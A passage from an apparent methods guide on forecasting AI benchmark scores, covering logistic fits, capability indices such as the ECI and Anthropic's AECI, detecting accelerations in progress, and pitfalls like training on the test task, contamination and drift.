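At 1,400, the log-odds are 0.20, which means a score of 55%. Pimpale and colleagues' own forecast is 54%.

If the Elo rating in January 2026 were 50 points lower than forecast, the same curve would give 39%, and if it were 50 points higher, 70%. The curve is also uncertain, because slopes of 0.010 and 0.015 fit the 14 models almost as well as 0.013 and give 46% and 61% at the forecast rating. The best model in the fit scored only 34%, so the data contain little information about the upper half of the curve.

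The harness matters as much as either step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness but 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a second forecast that included the best published results.

| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best harness, January 2026 | Date for 90%, best harness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
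| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%. For RE-Bench, the researchers forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1 in December 2026. The interval for the second date runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so the forecast is almost no help in predicting the timing.

### What the scores were at the start of 2026

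Progress on Cybench was much faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 82% for 2025, which is 16 points above the forecast for the best harness and 27 points above the forecast for the simple harness.

Other sources show how much the result depends on the test. The web page *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's results, lists 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges, but the model would have scored 78% even if it had failed the other five. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Someone who checked the 55% forecast against only that score might therefore think it was accurate.

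Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with 100% on Anthropic's 35 challenges. If this is the success rate for single attempts, as the page states, the model solved at least 87.5% of the full set, so it had reached or nearly reached the 90% mark two months before the 95% interval began.

The Cybench data may have been too limited for this forecast. The best model in the fit had solved 8 of the 40 challenges, and several had solved only one or two. For those models, one more solved challenge makes a large difference, since going from one to two raises the log-odds by 0.7. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which use more computation to answer each question.

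Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, had predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual best score as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Participants in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, which was also too high, although Epoch AI considers it fairly close. Pimpale and colleagues forecast almost the same score, 87%, so they were probably somewhat too high as well. Their logistic curve has a ceiling of 100%, but faulty tests in the benchmark may have kept real scores below that.

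The forecast of 54% is harder to check because it assumes a deliberately simple harness. Models had far exceeded 54% by mid-2025, but a fair test would run the best models of January 2026 in that harness.

There is also no direct check of the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73, though two sources assess other people's forecasts. Epoch AI describes the survey's median forecast for that benchmark as "basically right". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says two of its staff had expected faster progress than occurred.

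The survey's errors resemble those of the fitted curves. Its median forecast for Cybench was 62%, close to the 66% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast, and both were too low. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were close to 88% and apparently too high. People who forecast benchmark scores probably look at the same recent scores that an analyst uses to fit a curve, so agreement between a survey and a fitted curve is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

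### Extending the Rosetta Stone scale

A trend on a single benchmark ends when models reach its ceiling. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into one scale, so their trend covers a longer period. Among models that were the most capable at their release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line to models released before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. All the models that later set new records, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models. The researchers deliberately chose a date just before these models appeared, which made this a hard test of the method.

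The choice of starting point can matter more than the change in training methods. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 in June 2024. Extending a line through these two points gives about 2.0 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. Ho and colleagues' line came much closer because it used a longer history.

A strict backtest would also recalculate the capabilities using only the scores available in September 2024, because later results can change the values for earlier models.

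### Recalculating the time horizons

Ho and colleagues also express their forecast as a time horizon. Their text says that the horizon doubles about every 5 months, but a footnote calculates about 4. The doubling time follows from their formula for converting capability into a time horizon:

doubling time = ln(2) / (3.69 × annual rise in capability)

A rise of 0.55 units a year gives a doubling time of 0.34 years, or 4.1 months, so the footnote is right. The interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months, so the 5 months in the text matches the slowest rate in the interval.

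Their forecast for October 2028 also needs correcting. They give a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Starting from GPT-5's capability of 2.65 and adding three years of progress gives these results:

| Annual rise | Capability in October 2028 | Time horizon in hours | Weeks of 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 29.9 |

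The ends of the interval match the published ones, but the central value is 7.9 weeks instead of 17. These are calendar weeks of 168 hours, so 7.9 weeks is about 1,330 hours, or about 33 weeks of work at 40 hours a week.

The agreement at both ends suggests that the published interval includes only the uncertainty in the annual rise. It leaves out possible changes in the trend and the error in the formula that converts capability into a time horizon, so the real uncertainty is larger than 2.6 to 30 weeks.

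### The forecast and the ECI in September 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough check on the trend. A rise of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year, at about 24 points per unit. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150. The trend predicts an ECI of 164 thirteen months later, or 162 to 167 using the lower and upper estimates of the annual rise.

GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. The frontier therefore rose by 17 points instead of the 14 that the central trend predicts. This is about 0.66 units a year, close to the upper end of the interval. The difference may be partly because the 0.55 average includes a slower period before 2024.

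The comparison uses only two models, and Epoch AI has refitted the index with new benchmarks since the paper. Either could account for much of a difference as small as 3 points. Still, the forecast was reasonably good for a straight line that used no information about the new models.

Even this small error matters when the analyst converts capability into a benchmark score. Three ECI points are about 0.13 units on the original scale, so on a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model forecast to score 50% would actually score about 62%. Ho and colleagues suggest that for a single benchmark it may be better to extend the trend in its own scores, especially if performance depends on specialised skills. That requires enough models with scores between the floor and the ceiling, and the newest benchmarks often have none.

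## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

A forecast that extends a trend assumes that the pace of progress stays the same. An analyst can use a capability scale to check whether it has. Single benchmarks are poor evidence. If models master three benchmarks within a few months, progress may have sped up, or the three may have been about equally difficult. A combined scale accounts for the difficulty and slope of each benchmark.

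Epoch AI cautions that a slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) means nothing by itself, because the index's unit is arbitrary. Only the ratio of two slopes can show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

### Fitting two lines

The analyst keeps only the models that set a record when they were released, then fits two straight lines that meet at a break date T:

capability = a + s₁ · t (before T)

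capability = a + s₁ · T + s₂ · (t − T) (after T)

Here t is time in years, a is the starting level, and s₁ and s₂ are the annual rises before and after the break. The computer tries many dates for the break, T, and keeps the one that gives the smallest total squared error. The ratio s₂ / s₁ measures the change in pace.

Suppose five record models, released one year apart, have capabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. The best single line rises by 0.6 a year and misses the middle model by 0.24. Two lines that meet at the middle model fit all five exactly, with the pace doubling from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. But a better fit is not enough to establish a break, because two lines have two more numbers to adjust than one line and so can never fit worse.

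### False alarms in artificial data

Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In a typical set-up, they generated 600 models over ten years, made the trend steeper from 2027 and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They then removed scores near 0 or 100% and estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of slopes passed a threshold.

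With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations barely sooner. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

When the artificial trend had no acceleration, the method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A detection is therefore weak evidence of a real acceleration if accelerations are rare. Suppose one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method detects 90% of them. With a false alarm rate of 38%, about 21% of detections would be real. Even with a rate of 14%, the share would be about 42%.

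Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. In their summary of the paper, they add that a real acceleration may be gradual, which a single break date represents poorly.

### The acceleration of 2024

Several analyses of real models have found a faster pace since 2024. The first three rows of the table come from fits with a break date. The last row compares separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

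| Analysis | Break | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with earlier models | mid-2024 | – | – | about 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, ECI to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, ECI to September 2026 | reasoning models | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

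Ho and colleagues had set their threshold at 2, so their method would have narrowly missed this acceleration. They compare it with METR's finding that the doubling time of its time horizon may have fallen from 7 months to 4 in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. All four rows of the table use versions of the same collection of benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the most detail on how certain the break is. It fits lines to 17 record-setting models. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, favour two lines over one by factors of 13.5 and 5.7 respectively. Refitting the lines to 2,000 random resamples of the data gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and of March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

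Two lines scored better than one in 90% of the resamples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. These percentages measure how stable the break is in this dataset, but not how often a steady trend would produce a similar break by chance. Simulating a steady trend with the same scatter would give an estimate of that. Both criteria also count the break date as one ordinary parameter, although the computer chose it from 5,000 candidates, so they probably overstate the evidence for a break somewhat.

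Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a harder test, judging eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress had clearly sped up, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so it is unclear whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

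The separate lines may also explain why the fitted break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In September 2024, when those models came out, the line for reasoning models is already 4.7 ECI points above the other line, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A fit whose two lines have to meet cannot represent this sudden jump. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other one in February 2024, so a fit without a jump would put the break too early.

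There is no clear sign of a second break since then. Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3 points, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 167, which is within that interval.

### Several possible causes at once

A change in slope shows when progress sped up, but developers often change several things at about the same time. In 2024 they began to use more computation for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and built models that write out long reasoning. Epoch AI treats these as related but distinct changes. Because they came within a few months of each other, the date of the change in slope cannot show how much each contributed.

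Reinforcement learning could explain why three of the four measures in Epoch AI's test accelerated and the fourth did not. The three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reward correct ones. The fourth is an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

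Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the ECI. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if the time horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. A claim that progress has accelerated should therefore name the scale.

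### Separating compute from better methods

If analysts know how much training compute each model used, they can try to split progress into the part due to compute and the part due to better methods. Ho and colleagues do this with their compute formula, capability = k · ln(C) + b. If b, the quality of the training recipe, rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with compute reduced by a factor of

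exp(Δb / k)

With their average values, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the factor is e^1.77, which gives their central estimate of about 6.

Their range of 1 to 50 is wide mainly because k is hard to estimate from three small families and appears in the denominator of an exponent. If Δb stayed at 0.297, a k of 0.20 would give a factor of 4.4 and a k of 0.12 would give 11.9. A low k also raises Δb, because compute then explains less of the observed progress and better methods explain more. Together, these effects give a factor of about 20 for the LLaMA 3.1 family, compared with 4 for LLaMA 2. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

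Other methods do not narrow the range much. Estimating k from all models together gives a factor of about 3, though this method probably counts some gains from better recipes as gains from compute. A regression on compute and release date gives 20. Comparing individual models of similar capability gives factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can be unreliable. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would amount to a factor of 244 million if extrapolated to a year.

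Even rough values of k can help rule out some explanations of a change in pace. If k is 0.168, training compute alone could raise the slope from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year only if its annual growth factor became 7.4 times as large. Fivefold annual growth, for example, would have to become 37-fold. Developers could hardly have hidden such a surge, so better methods more likely explain most of the 2024 acceleration.

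But b includes everything except training compute. Better data, longer reasoning and ideas from researchers all raise it. Research done by AI systems would raise it too, so we cannot tell from b whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Anthropic's index

In 2026, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to check whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. It introduced the AECI in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

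The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of results, so AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. Using its record-setting models, Anthropic divided the slope after a break point by the slope before it. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

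The lowest of these ratios is about the size of the industry-wide acceleration in 2024, but there is less evidence for it. Anthropic's trend includes only a few models, and the latest break leaves hardly any data for the second line. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could favour the model or count against it.

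Measuring the slope on the day of a record release can also exaggerate the pace of progress, as the Anthropic models in Epoch AI's public table show. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the company's best ECI rose at 14 points a year. From Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, it rose at 22 points a year, an apparent acceleration. No newer model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August, so the rate from Opus 4.6 to that date was only 13 points a year.

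Anthropic tried to guard against this error by recalculating the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. This shows whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

A single strong model can also reflect a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and discusses whether a faster trend has begun. Anthropic says it does not know whether the faster pace will continue.

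### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct is that staff traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail but withheld it from the public because the research is sensitive, so the public must largely trust a company that has an interest in the answer.

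The second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. This is a sound reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means the index can't be used as an early warning, because if a model speeds up research, the effect appears only in its successors.

Third, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, and their estimates averaged about fourfold. Research also needs compute to test ideas, so overall progress should speed up by less. Anthropic estimates that the speedup is less than twofold and says that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as a power of productivity, this implies that a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both inputs are uncertain because staff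 estimated their own productivity and Anthropic had to estimate how much productivity gains speed up progress.

Finally, some employees claimed in the first weeks that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, because it followed up only on positive claims.

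Anthropic based its decision on everyday use of the model rather than on the index. Its staff found that the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

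Any research contribution by Mythos Preview itself could only show up in later results. Anthropic included a section on the AECI trajectory in the system cards for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

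## When the fitted relation stops holding

An observational scaling law can still hold when progress speeds up. If model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, as Ruan and colleagues assume, better training moves new models further along the same curve. Predictions fail when models with the same capability scores no longer get the same target score, or when the older models' results never determined the curve.

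### Training on the test task

Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and many train with this in mind. They may add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose between data mixtures by comparing benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It requires no access to the test questions, and they don't consider it cheating. But it makes the scores of models trained for a kind of task hard to compare with those of other models.

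They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log(C) − c) + θ · N

where r is the score from guessing, C is training compute and c marks the point at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

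Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data and repeated the comparison. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also tested ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. In the usual "cloze" format, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the answers and the model picks one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in points.

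| Benchmark and format | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant, so the newer models' average lead almost disappeared. The best newer models were still slightly better than the best older ones with the same compute, but their lead was only about a fifth or a sixth as large as before.

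After fine-tuning, the models' scores still varied, and compute and date group together explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than their original versions. These gains were close to the lead that newer models had.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test. The older models may have caught up by gaining mathematical ability that the newer ones already had.

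Training a model for a base benchmark can raise its forecast for an unrelated task. MMLU has a weight of 2.34 in Ruan and colleagues' AgentBench formula, so an extra 7.3 points on MMLU adds 0.17 to the predicted log-odds, or about 4 points of accuracy near 50%. Skill at answering multiple-choice questions probably doesn't make a model a better agent, so the forecast would be too high. If developers train for the target task more than for the base benchmarks, the forecast will be too low.

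The fitted relation may no longer hold if its predictions for the newest models are mostly too high or mostly too low, or if those models' lead over older ones depends on the question format. On MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points with multiple-choice questions to 0.8 with cloze scoring.

Fine-tuning every model on the same data is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU hours for fine-tuning and 400 for evaluation. Fine-tuning also requires access to the models' weights or to a fine-tuning service from the developer. Cloze scoring takes less compute, but it requires answer probabilities, which many developers of proprietary models don't provide.

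The choice of training data matters too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on different sets of 1,000 reasoning examples. Its accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on a single solved example. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without the correct answers and receives a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the solved example changed the result by less than 1 point.

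Both remedies measure how well a model could do after preparation, so a forecast of how released models will score should still use unadjusted results on the target task.

### Contamination

Contamination, the leak of test questions into the training data, is a narrower problem than training on the test task. A model that has memorised the answers can do well on those questions without doing better on new ones of the same kind, whereas training on the task also helps with new questions in that format.

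The experiments with question formats suggest that contamination was not the main reason for the newer models' lead. A model that had memorised the content of ARC-Challenge should have an advantage in both formats, but the newer models led only in multiple choice. This doesn't show that contamination is rare, since a few contaminated models would hardly change the average of 56 models.

An isolated jump in scores is a typical warning sign. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives the example of Benchmaxx, a model built on Llama-3.2 1B that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest level of MATH. The next-best models with the same base reached 36% and 8%. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce a genuine improvement in several related models.

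They also looked for contamination across many models at once, using the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the older MATH-500:

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β · log-odds(MATH-500) + γ · L

L is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME questions could have begun to leak, and 0 for earlier models. A positive γ means the later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Among 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the test found no clear contamination but could not rule out a modest amount. Even a significant result would not have established contamination, because new training methods might help more with hard competition problems than with easier ones.

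Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Even if such a search finds no matches, the model may still have trained on similar tasks.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to rely on private or newly written questions. But older models must also be tested on new questions before anyone can fit a curve. Refitting the formula without each base benchmark in turn also helps. If removing one benchmark changes the forecast a lot, that benchmark should be examined more closely.

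### Drift between generations

The relation between compute and scores can also change gradually as training improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* measures this change by estimating the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. This score shows what a developer with that much compute can hope to achieve after fine-tuning, and it is less sensitive to a single outlier than the highest score would be.

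The researchers find the boundary by quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises errors above and below the curve equally. Quantile regression instead uses the penalty

penalty = max(0.98 · d, −0.02 · d)

where d is the model's actual score minus the score on the curve. A model 10 points above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the total as a model 10 points below it. Suppose 100 models used the same amount of compute, with 2 above the curve and 98 below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 for each point and increases it by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so the curve is already in the best place.

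The curve is S-shaped with an adjustable floor and ceiling:

boundary = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀(C))

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and C is the compute used to train the base model, before fine-tuning.

The researchers divided models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the following period. The table also gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated without dividing the data into periods.

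| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Result in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | some upward drift early on |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56% | stable |
| MATH, level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | clear upward drift |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 54% | stable |
| GPQA (science) | 42% | stable |

On the four stable tasks, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is fairly loose, because a task would still count as stable if 4% of later models were above the boundary, twice the intended share.

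The test was also fairly easy, because most of the periods lasted only three months and many of the later models were built on older base models. Llama-3 8B, for example, was the base for more than 100 models in every period. Each test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it did not check extrapolation to larger models.

A further check used about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all the best scores, except on MATH, where progress came mainly from models with a lot of compute. This check covers a longer period, but a boundary that was too high would also have passed it.

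Small changes can add up over several years. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models. The MMLU-Pro boundary was stable at equal compute, so part of its rise may have come from training models of the same size on more data.

An observational scaling law can still hold despite such drift if the base benchmarks and the target improve together. But the boundary for MATH rose while those for BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MMLU-Pro stayed almost the same. A formula that predicted the best MATH scores from the other three would probably have underestimated the scores of later models.

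A forecaster can detect drift by counting how many new models exceed the old boundary. If the boundary hasn't moved, about 4 of 200 should exceed it. If 12 do, it has probably moved, unless most of the 12 are versions of one base model. If the boundary has moved, the forecaster should refit the curve to recent models, although this corrects the forecast only after the change has happened.

Regular refitting does not require evaluating every model. With a selection method similar to V-optimality that also weighs each model's cost, the researchers got nearly the same boundaries as a full evaluation at about 20% of the cost, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. The method uses an initial curve to decide which models are informative, so a forecaster who suspects a large change should also evaluate some models the method did not choose.

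### New training methods and old benchmarks

A new training method can change the relation between benchmarks, as reinforcement learning has for reasoning models. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on mathematical tasks of varying difficulty but had negligible effects on other kinds of task.

Such uneven gains can distort a forecast in either direction. Suppose a new method raises a model's GSM8K score by 20 points and changes nothing else, including how well the model performs as an agent. Ruan and colleagues' AgentBoard formula, which gives GSM8K a weight of 2.28, would raise a 50% forecast to 61%. Their AgentBench formula, which gives it a weight of −0.42, would lower the same forecast to 48%.

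Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks also depend differently on model size. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates general capability from what is specific to each benchmark. Size still strongly affected the part specific to MMLU-Pro, but hardly affected the parts specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Similarly, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, where later training makes much more difference.

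Many older benchmarks have also stopped distinguishing between models. The same paper examined the first Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks were all among Ruan and colleagues' eight inputs. By the third of four periods, scores had stopped improving, and only MMLU still showed a clear relation with compute.

The old measures also appear to keep much of their value when all models receive the same additional training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in one controlled domain, a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicted its accuracy afterwards. Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average, but the lead almost disappeared after all the models received the same preparation. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained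 on a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage.

Most of those comparisons used models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the largest reasoning models. Still, they suggest the main danger is mixing models with and without the new training in one table.

A forecaster can look for unusual models by estimating each model's benchmark scores from its capability scores and comparing them with the actual scores. In the earlier example with four models, the estimates for StarCoder from PC-1 alone would be 38% on MMLU and 24% on HumanEval, while its actual scores are 32% and 34%. If many new models show large differences in the same direction, the old components no longer describe them well.

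The analyst can correct for this by adding a base benchmark for the ability that has changed and refitting the formula with reasoning models included. If there are enough reasoning models, the analyst can also give them their own constant α. This requires results on the target task from several models with the new training, and the refitted formula may still fail when another new method appears.

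### The flat part of the curve

Sometimes the relation hasn't changed, but the older models' scores were too low to reveal it. The same problem affects estimates of new benchmarks' difficulty on the Rosetta Stone scale. The next table compares two logistic curves. Curve A has a slope of 1 and reaches 50% at a capability of 3. Curve B has a slope of 1.5 and reaches 50% at a capability of 2.

| Capability | Curve A | Curve B |
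|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% |
| 4 | 73% | 95% |

Below 5%, the curves are never more than 0.7 points apart, which is less than one question on a 100-question benchmark. Using only the model at a capability of −1, an analyst would need about 1,200 questions for the difference between the curves to be twice the standard error. At a capability of 2, the curves are 23 points apart.

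If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, as it does on the scale of Ho and colleagues, the two curves reach 50% almost two years apart.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate from low scores. A curve that levels off at 50%, perhaps because half the tasks are faulty, can match curve A to within 0.1 points in the first three rows. But at a capability of 4, it predicts 43%, while curve A predicts 73%. The analyst could not detect this difference from any measure of fit to the weak models.

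If even the best model in the fit scores low, the fitted relation may not hold for the target model. The analyst should then vary the curve's ceiling as well as its slope and keep all the curves that fit about equally well. If these curves predict scores from 27% to 50% for the target model, the forecast should give that range.

Training weak models on the task can raise their scores above chance. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on 64,000 examples, the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of 23. A straight line in log-compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The resulting curve applies to models with that fine-tuning, so the analyst still has to estimate how models without it would score.

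Changing the scoring rule sometimes helps. On MMLU, cloze scoring made the trend smoother, but the sudden rise remained with the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. If no such change works, the only safe option is to wait for a few models with higher scores.

### A checklist for published forecasts

- Find out whether the forecaster started from a model's actual benchmark scores, a planned amount of compute or a release date.
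- Look up the highest target score in the fit, and be wary if it is below about 10%.
- Check that the test models were stronger and newer than those in the fit, and that some came from model families the forecaster had left out entirely.
- See whether the errors for the newest models are mostly in one direction.
- Compare the training methods. A curve fitted before reasoning models existed needs a new test before anyone applies it to them.
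- Check when the test questions became public and whether the result holds without the base benchmark most likely to have leaked.
- Make sure that all scores in a column come from the same harness and benchmark version.
- Read what the interval includes. It should cover errors in the capability forecast, the shape of the curve and the scatter of individual models.
- Look for the date of the fit and a comparison with later results. If newer models are available, test the old formula on them before refitting it.
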